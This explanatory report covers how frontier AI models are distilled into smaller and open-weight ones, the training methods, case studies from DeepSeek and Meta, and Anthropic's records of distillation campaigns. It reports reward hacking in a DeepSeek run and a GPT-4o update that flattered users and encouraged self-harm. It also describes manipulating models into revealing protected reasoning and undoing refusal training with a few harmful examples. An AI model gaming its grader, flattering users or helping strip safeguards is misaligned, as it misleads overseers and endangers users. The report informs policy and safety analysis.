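# Distilling frontier AI models into open-weight releases, and whether less capable labs are safer or more dangerous

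## Open weights, distillation and the labs involved

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. AI companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Some also distill a competitor's model, with permission or against the competitor's rules, and can then publish the student for anyone to download. Distillation became a political issue in the United States in 2026, when lawmakers and security agencies took up complaints that Chinese companies were distilling American models.

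### Weights and access to them

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines as "the parameters that determine how the model generates outputs". Training adjusts these numbers. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further without asking its maker. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, put the file for a leading model at several terabytes.

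An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model stays on its developer's or a partner's servers, and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and code. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the weights, training data and code, such as the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle. The chip company Nvidia's Nemotron models fall somewhere in between, because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data. The weights matter most for risk because they are enough to run and alter the model. A developer can also open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release.

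The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A less capable lab is one whose best model trails the frontier, whether or not the lab publishes its weights. For example, the French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 without publishing the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranked it among models competing with Chinese ones that were already months old.

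### Which safeguards come with a download

Developers train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and picks up most of its general knowledge. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents its training unusually fully, reports using 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for the main part of this phase. Building the pre-trained model took over 90% of the project's computing. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools.

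Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. System-level safeguards, by contrast, are the request and answer filters, account monitoring, identity checks and bans that a provider runs around the model on its own servers. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user can trivially switch it off.

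Developers also lose the power to withdraw a faulty model once they release its weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

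Refusal training is still in place when someone downloads a model, but the new owner may be able to undo it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which itself publishes open weights, states that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. It also states that a small number of harmful training examples can undo this training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples. "Only" is slightly too strong, because the framework also recommends removing hazardous material from the pre-training data, and an attacker can't unlock knowledge the model never learned. A user can still give the model the missing documents, however.

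Users also get past the guardrails of closed models with carefully worded prompts, and if a provider lets customers fine-tune a model (train it a little further), that can override the guardrails too. But the provider can watch for this and cut off the customer. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it tried to keep some of that control for a while by giving vetted security partners access first, then offering the model through an API, and publishing the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

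### What distillation is, and what it is not

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model and trains another on the responses. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that the developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. Google researchers developed the best-known early version in 2015 for image and speech recognition. According to Toner, distillation is commonly used with language models to produce training data in bulk.

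Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once, with all its abilities, whereas a distiller gets only the model's answers and must still use them to train a student model, which has its own weights. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot "steal" a model wholesale. Distillation also gets past companies' defences against weight theft, since it requires no access to the weights. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the model into revealing its protected reasoning, the step-by-step working that OpenAI withholds from users, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

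Engineers can also shrink a model directly, by deleting weights that contribute little (pruning) or by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization). Both methods modify the model's own weights, whereas distillation trains a different model, which may have a different design.

Unlike distillation, learning a method from a published paper does not involve the outputs of anyone's model. The method might be how to arrange the parts of a model, or in what order to train it. Toner calls methods that companies keep private "algorithmic secrets" and notes that a single sentence may be enough to reveal one. Open and closed developers also borrow techniques from each other all the time, so two models can become similar without either having been trained on the other's outputs.

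### With and without permission

The least controversial case is a lab distilling its own model. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The image-generation company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller ones and released those with open weights.

A lab can also distil from someone else's model with permission, or from open weights under a licence that allows it. OpenAI sells tools that business customers use to train custom versions of its models. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models, writes in the Interconnects essay *The distillation panic* that Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models.

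Unauthorised distillation means distilling from a model whose provider forbids that use or has denied the user access. The big American providers generally forbid customers to build competing language models with their APIs, but Lambert writes that they have mostly left the rule unenforced and that many start-ups and research groups have very likely broken it. Toner describes academic distillation as largely accepted so long as nobody is building a commercial rival. At the other extreme, companies open thousands of accounts under false identities and trick the model into revealing its reasoning. Lambert would call that jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation. The distinction has some merit, because using a false identity and training a model are separate acts, and a person can train a forbidden competitor from an account opened under their real identity. The training process and what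 the student model learns are the same in either case.

CNAS defines adversarial distillation as the extraction of AI capabilities at scale, through unauthorised access to American AI systems or the infrastructure behind them, to develop models for a foreign adversary or for entities under an adversary's jurisdiction or direction. This is narrower than unauthorised distillation because it requires a foreign adversary. OpenAI uses the same term without that requirement, to mean systematically taking a model's outputs or reasoning without permission to "help train, reproduce, or improve another model".

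An American start-up that trained a rival to Claude through thousands of fake accounts would meet OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's. CNAS includes anyone under an adversary's jurisdiction, so a private Chinese company qualifies even if it has no dealings with its government. That definition suits a paper on national security, but it is a poor guide to how common unauthorised distillation is because it leaves out distillation between American companies. Elon Musk, for example, answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled from OpenAI.

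### A hard case: the document reader

Lambert's essay describes a case in which it is hard to say, under any of these definitions, whether a model was distilled from GPT. A developer uses a GPT model to label some data, trains a small document-reading model on the labels, uses that model to convert a huge stock of PDFs into clean text, and trains a new language model on the text.

In *olmOCR*, Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to train a model that converts PDFs into plain text for language models to learn from. They also tried Claude Sonnet 3.5, which cost too much, and Gemini 1.5, which returned errors on many pages because its output came too close to its own training data. GPT-4o transcribed about 260,000 pages, and they used those transcriptions to train a model with seven billion weights, starting from an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba.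 In a word-by-word comparison, the trained model's output matched GPT-4o's at 87.5%, while two runs of GPT-4o matched each other at 95.4%. Converting a million pages cost about $190 with the trained model and $6,240 with GPT-4o at its discounted bulk rate.

Ai2 then ran the reader over its collection of academic PDFs. The filtered text made up 805 billion tokens, or 13.6%, of the *Olmo 3* pre-training mix.

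The reader was clearly distilled from GPT-4o. Whether Olmo 3 was too depends on what counts as "outputs". The words in those 805 billion tokens are those of the people who wrote the papers. GPT-4o influenced only things such as the order in which the reader transcribes the columns on a page, how it lays out tables, and the mistakes it makes. To measure the effect of better transcription, Poznanski and colleagues trained two versions of an earlier Olmo model on the same papers, one with text from an older extraction tool and one with text from their reader. The average score across six benchmarks was 53.9 with the older tool and 55.2 with the reader. The gain came from cleaner copies of human writing, so it would be odd to describe it as GPT-4o's abilities passing into Olmo.

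A broader definition gives another answer. CNAS counts data cleaning, in which a strong model removes errors and duplicates from a training set, as one of four methods of distillation, and a document reader does much the same job. OpenAI's phrase "help train" is wide enough too. On the narrower and more useful reading, this chain does not make Olmo 3 a student of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o helped to make it. Had the intermediate model written solutions to mathematics problems instead of copying pages, the content itself would have traced back to GPT-4o and the answer would be yes. (Ai2 did distil from other models elsewhere in Olmo 3's training.)

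A lab in such a chain may also have every right to use its immediate teacher and still be training on the product of unauthorised distillation. CNAS observes that once one Chinese developer has built what it took from an American model into its own model, other Chinese developers can freely distil from the Chinese model. If the weights are open, anyone else can too.

### The developers

OpenAI makes the GPT models and ChatGPT; its main models are closed, but it released the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025. Anthropic makes Claude, which is closed. Google has the closed Gemini models and a smaller open-weight family, Gemma. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did much to establish open-weight releases with its Llama models from 2023. It returned to them in October 2026 with a model of 816 billion weights, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model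 to Date* (2026).

The other recurring developers are all Chinese and all publish open weights. DeepSeek became widely known with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models and released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen family, which other developers often use as a starting point for their own models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. MiniMax makes the M series, whose licence calls for a separate agreement with larger commercial users. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names all five among the companies it accuses of distilling without permission, though it calls distillation itself a legitimate technique.

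### Two questions in dispute

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities spread without them. For system-level safeguards, this is true of any model that leaves its provider's servers, distilled or not. Whether a distilled model also fails to pick up the teacher's refusals and other habits is an empirical question. Sources also disagree about how much distillation improves capability. CNAS believes it gives Chinese developers a reliable way to stay close behind. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, regards it as the start of a long post-training process in which it now matters less than it did.

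The other question is whether being behind the frontier makes a lab safer. A weaker model is less useful to an attacker, so Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for releases well below the frontier. But they also hold that an open-weight model becomes dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because anyone can modify it and nobody monitors its use. The answer may differ between misuse, where people deliberately use a model to do harm, and loss of control, where the model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence.

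## How a small model learns from a large one

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. In distillation, the large model is called the teacher and the small model the student. A developer can train the student on the teacher's probabilities, on the teacher's finished text, or on the teacher's assessment of text the student wrote. These methods require different access to the teacher, which matters because a customer of a closed model usually sees only finished text.

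### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small models to reproduce the probabilities that a large model gave to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. A model converts its scores $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ like this:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities but keeps their order. If a teacher gives three possible next words scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities at $T=1$ are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At $T=2$ they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the two less likely words have much more influence on training.

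The student learns from the teacher's softened probabilities and from the correct answer, where there is one. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is a weighted sum:

$$L = w\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + (1-w)\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probabilities, $q$ is the student's, $y$ is the correct answer, and the superscript is the temperature. $H$ is the cross-entropy, $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target. Softened targets produce gradients about $1/T^2$ as large, and multiplying by $T^2$ compensates. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight $w$ on the teacher's probabilities.

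Suppose a student model gives the same three words scores of 2, 0 and 1. At $T=2$, its probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. Training changes each score in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities, so it raises the first word's score (0.51 against the teacher's 0.67), raises the second's slightly (0.19 against 0.24) and lowers the third's (0.31 against 0.09). Training on the correct answer alone would have lowered the scores of both other words. The student also learns from the teacher's probabilities that the second word is a better mistake than the third. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a good model is very unlikely to label a garbage truck, but even less likely to label a carrot.

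"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network misread 67 of the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way misread 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it misread 74. In another test, every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after one number, its baseline score for that digit, was corrected. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

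A language model's possible answers are tokens, and its vocabulary can contain 200,000 of them. The distiller needs the probabilities the teacher assigns to these tokens at every position in the text, and normally needs a student that divides text into the same tokens. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes closed services as hiding these probabilities from customers, along with the training data and the model's design. Providers have a clear commercial reason to hide the probabilities, because publishing them would make copying cheaper. Used as soft targets, they carry more information per example, and Hinton and colleagues found that a student can often learn from much less data with them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its probabilities.

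### Training on the teacher's writing

Without the probabilities, a distiller can still collect the teacher's answers, throw out the bad ones and train the student to predict the rest token by token. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. This is the ordinary loss from pre-training, applied to text by the teacher. In the example above, the student would usually see the first word and sometimes the second, and the distiller would need many answers to the same prompt to work out the proportions that a single list of probabilities contains.

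The text may be only an answer or may include the reasoning trace. If the distiller can check the final answer, as in most mathematics, it can request several attempts at each problem and keep only the traces that reach the correct answer. This method, called rejection sampling, can make the training set more accurate than the teacher's average answer.

*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness in this method. The student is trained only to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake early on, it must then continue a kind of text that it never saw in training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

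### Scoring the student's writing

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student do the writing. ("On-policy" means that training uses the model's own current output.) The student answers a prompt, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point, and training shifts the student towards the teacher's probabilities. The student then answers new prompts and the cycle repeats. Most recent versions minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

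$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim q} \left[ \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \right]$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i \log (q_i/p_i)$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. The formula sums this divergence over every token of an answer and averages the total over answers the student wrote.

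In practice, each token receives a score of $\log p(y_t) - \log q(y_t)$, where $p$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $q$ is the student's (*Muted Distillation*, 2026). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the score is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.01, the score is −3.4 and training makes it less likely.

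"Reverse" refers to the order of the two models in the formula, which matters when the student is too small to copy everything the teacher does. Suppose the teacher starts half its proofs with algebra and half with a diagram, while the student always starts with algebra. The reverse divergence at that step is only 0.69, but the forward divergence, which puts the teacher first, is infinite because the student gives no probability to something the teacher often does. A forward objective therefore pushes a weak student to spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, including things the student does badly, while a reverse objective lets it settle on one approach that the teacher is also likely to use.

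The student's answers become less varied as a result. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) adds the forward divergence at tokens where the teacher is uncertain. Across six sets of mathematics problems, this helped a four-billion-weight student solve about five percentage points more of the problems within eight attempts, while two smaller students gained one to two and a half points. Agarwal and colleagues had already found that which divergence works better depends on the task.

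Their original experiments used a teacher of about three billion weights and students of 77 million to 800 million. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the older methods did on summarising, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic problems. The method isn't suitable for a completely untrained student, whose text would be too poor for the teacher's scores to mean much, so they began with students that had already been fine-tuned.

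A teacher can also transfer a way of working without the student being rewarded for correct answers. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), about open training software, reports that one version of a Qwen model taught another to use shorter reasoning while preserving its performance. A student can have several specialist teachers, with each prompt going to the one for its subject.

The full objective requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the 16 tokens the student rates most likely, and the simplest version needs only the probability of the token the student wrote. All three require the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote. A service that returns only answers can't provide these, so on-policy distillation mainly suits labs whose teacher is their own model or one with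 open weights.

### Grades and practice tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer's paper on its reasoning model, compares 16 attempts at each question and gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

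where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. If four attempts are right and earn 1 while the other twelve earn 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Every token in an attempt shares the same score. If all 16 attempts fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. A weak model that faces hard problems is often in this position, whereas on-policy distillation would still give it a score for every token.

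A program can check a mathematical answer or run code. For other tasks, a stronger model can grade the answers. DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 judge whether the new model's answer agreed with a reference answer. To measure helpfulness, it had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and trained a separate reward model on 66,000 pairs where the verdict was clear. A model can learn to produce answers that such a grader overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. This happened in one of DeepSeek's runs, where the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell.

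A stronger model can also write the practice tasks and checklists for marking them. Grades and tasks are text, so a customer of a closed service can obtain them. They pass on less of the teacher's content than written answers do, because the student has to produce the solutions itself. Developers can also combine grading with on-policy distillation, using a single objective that rewards good answers and penalises distance from the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues did this to reduce false statements in summaries.

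### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early in 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open-weight models on answers from ChatGPT and claimed that their models nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights, GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's original LLaMA, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online.

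The imitation models did almost no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and more imitation data didn't help. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-weight model fell from 20% to 15% after training on ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Yet crowd workers who compared answers without knowing their source rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

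The student models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question used one 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. One imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method was completely wrong, although it had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary.

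Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training and that a modest amount of fine-tuning only makes that knowledge easier to bring out. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student never learned, training on them rewards the student for guessing fluently. Starting from a larger base model improved the student far more than adding imitation data.

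A narrower experiment in the same paper had better results. The researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling those in Natural Questions and trained the same 13-billion-weight model on these alone. It scored 27%, closing more than half of the gap. So imitation could improve a particular skill if the training data concentrated on it. The paper covered only fairly simple ways of collecting answers and noted that using the stronger model as a grader might work better.

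### DeepSeek's distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models distilled to reason the same way. It trained the smaller models on 804,745 samples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in programming, about 20,000 in science and logic, and 177,812 on general subjects such as writing and factual questions. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens each, for a total of roughly 4.3 billion.

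For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek generated several attempts at each problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. Its paper describes the set as generated with DeepSeek-R1, but according to the data appendix, the reasoning samples came from an intermediate version of R1, after the first round of reinforcement learning. Part of the general material came from data made for V3. DeepSeek also used the set to train R1 itself.

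The students started as other companies' open-weight models. Four were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the two smallest of which were specialised in mathematics, and two were Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek fine-tuned each one with two to three passes over the samples. It did not use reinforcement learning on them, although it expected that doing so would improve them further. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

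| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
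| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The row for reinforcement learning only shows the same 32-billion-weight Qwen base without distillation. DeepSeek instead trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled model scored higher on every test, and led by 25.6 percentage points on AIME.

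This comparison fairly shows what a lab gets for its effort once a good teacher exists, but it leaves out the cost of the teacher. DeepSeek put the cost of producing the samples at about $10,000, assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour. On the same basis, R1's post-training, which relied on reinforcement learning, cost about $294,000, and its base model cost much more. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that progress beyond the best existing models may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

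Small models seem to gain the most from having a teacher. When DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on its own models of 7 and 16 billion weights, their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Size does not fully explain this, though, because a 7-billion-weight Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the standard version.

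Labs no longer have to choose between distillation and reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 models of 2025 used on-policy distillation from larger models in the family, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced their result, matching reinforcement learning on reasoning tests at a fraction of the cost. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a 30-billion-weight model, found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning consistently gave better results than going straight from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. This is more useful guidance for today's labs than DeepSeek's comparison of the two methods used separately.

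### Why reasoning traces made a difference

The 2023 imitators mostly learned from final answers. A small model learns very little from the answer to a hard problem because it can't reproduce the calculation behind it in one step. A reasoning trace breaks that calculation into steps that are each fairly easy to predict from the last. It also contains checks, corrections and changes of approach, which a small model can learn and use on new problems. Unlike imitating ChatGPT's lists, which only changed how answers looked, imitating the style of a trace changes which answer the model reaches.

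A student that writes reasoning traces also uses more computation per question, which partly makes up for its small size. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, because GPT-4o started each attempt afresh and couldn't correct the previous one.

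The two studies also differed in ways other than the traces. DeepSeek used much stronger base models, and its training set was nearly 30 times the size of the largest one Gudibande and colleagues used. The set contained only correct solutions to the reasoning problems. Three-quarters of its samples were mathematics or programming, the areas where the students improved most, which fits the 2023 finding that imitation works for skills the data covers heavily. Because DeepSeek changed all this at once, its experiment doesn't show how much the traces contributed. They are still the most likely explanation for the size of the jump on AIME, where a correct answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

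### What a small student cannot hold

The 1.5-billion-weight student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but on the science questions of GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8% to GPT-4o's 49.9%. Random guessing among the four options would get 25%. Competition mathematics takes a lot of working but relies on a limited set of facts. Science questions require more knowledge, and a model can't reason its way to a measured value or a date it never stored. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of size, because this student's base model specialized in mathematics and only about 10,000 of the training samples dealt with science.

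A student's limited capacity affects distillation in general. Hinton and colleagues found that temperature mattered little when the student network had at least 300 units per layer, but with only 30, moderate temperatures worked better than high ones. High temperatures make the student match even the scores of very unlikely answers, and a tiny network seems to do better by ignoring them. Reverse KL similarly lets a student leave out some of the ways the teacher might answer.

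A small model can use a search tool or a set of documents to look up facts it lacks. This makes it more useful than its memory alone would suggest, provided it can search well and judge what it finds, both of which distillation can teach.

### How labs make small open models from their own large ones

Google says it trained its Gemma 3 models with distillation, and Meta says it distilled Llama 4 Maverick from a larger model called Behemoth. According to Meta's Muse Glimmer report, the earlier method blended soft and hard targets throughout training, as in Hinton and colleagues' formula. Distilled models can still be large. Maverick has about 400 billion weights and needs a server with several data-centre processors.

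Gemma 4, released in 2026, includes models from 2.3 to 31 billion weights. At four bits per weight, the smallest needs a little over 1 gigabyte for its weights and the largest about 16. The Gemma 4 report attributes the models' modest hardware needs to training that prepares the weights for quantization and to using less memory to store a conversation. Neither technique shows that a model was trained to learn from a larger one.

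Meta released Muse Glimmer on August 10, 2026, under a licence that allows commercial use, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It was the company's first open-weight language model since Llama and came two months before the far larger Muse Spark Open. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, and the report describes in unusual detail how a lab distils its own model.

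Meta began distilling Muse Spark, the teacher, into Muse Glimmer, the student, during pre-training. At each position in the text, Meta recorded the 256 highest scores that Muse Spark produced during its own pre-training, out of a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens. For the first 95% of its pre-training, Muse Glimmer learned only to match those scores. For the last 5% it learned from the actual next token, because discarding the other scores slightly distorts the teacher's predictions. In the next stage Meta added artificial data, including reasoning traces. It went back to the ordinary next-token loss for long documents and records of agents at work, because the teacher's probabilities were less reliable there.

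To post-train Muse Glimmer, Meta collected attempts at tasks from several of Muse Spark's reinforcement-learning runs and kept the attempts that earned high rewards. It deleted the grading information and threw out any attempt that named Muse Spark, so that Muse Glimmer wouldn't learn to call itself by that name. Meta fine-tuned Muse Glimmer on a mix that included these attempts and human-written data, then trained it with on-policy distillation, followed by reinforcement learning.

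Meta also generated many of the practice tasks. It created imaginary users, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of email, calendar entries and documents, then had a model invent tasks for an assistant and checklists for grading them. To teach discretion with personal information, Meta gave Muse Spark detailed privacy instructions when generating example conversations, then removed the instructions before training the student, which learned to behave as if it had been given them.

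The language model takes up 55.7 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, too much for any consumer graphics card. Meta compressed it to under 20 gigabytes by storing most weights in four to six bits. The larger of the two compressed versions is for machines with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, the amount on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, and the smaller is for machines with 24. Across 15 tests, average accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.6% for the larger version and 74.8% for the smaller.

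Meta's own figures only partly support its claim that Muse Glimmer is state of the art for its size. On MCPAtlas, a test of tool use, it scored 75.5%, against 62.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and 54.2% for Gemma 4's largest model. Qwen did better at operating a computer desktop (75.6% against 65.9%) and working in a command line (60.7% against 51.7%). Muse Glimmer was also slightly behind both rivals on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but well ahead of them in a test of research with a search tool. One would expect roughly this pattern if distillation passes on ways of working more easily than facts. But the three models also differ in training data and design, so these scores don't measure how much Muse Glimmer gained from its teacher.

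An outside developer couldn't have followed this recipe when Muse Glimmer came out. Raschka notes in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that Muse Spark was then available only through Meta's API. A paying customer could have used it to collect answers, grades and practice tasks. Meta also had the scores it had recorded in pre-training and thousands of attempts already sorted by reward, and it could have the teacher assess any text token by token. Publishing a teacher's weights lets everyone else compute its probabilities too, but doesn't give them the records the lab kept while training it.

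## How much rival labs' models owe to distillation

American officials and companies often treat three claims about Chinese models as one: that Chinese labs trained on American models' outputs without permission, that this improved the Chinese models, and that the labs couldn't have built them any other way. Each claim needs different evidence. A provider's server records can establish whether a lab collected a model's answers. Testing whether the answers helped requires comparing models trained with and without them, which normally only the lab can do. Whether the lab needed the answers depends on what it would have done instead.

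### Anthropic's records

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its response. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, which targeted tool use and coding by agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer). Moonshot's 3.4 million covered agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 targeted reasoning, the grading of answers against checklists, and versions of politically sensitive questions that would be safe under Chinese censorship.

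Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence" by matching IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and its timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

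Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds Alibaba, Z.ai, the electronics maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime to the original three labs, bringing the total to seven, and gives volumes for five of them. The table shows the minimum number of exchanges in each disclosure.

| Lab | February 2026 | September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
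| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Alibaba accounts for most of the increase. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026), Anthropic reported nearly 29 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to senators in June, so most of Alibaba's 151 million either came later or were missing from the first count.

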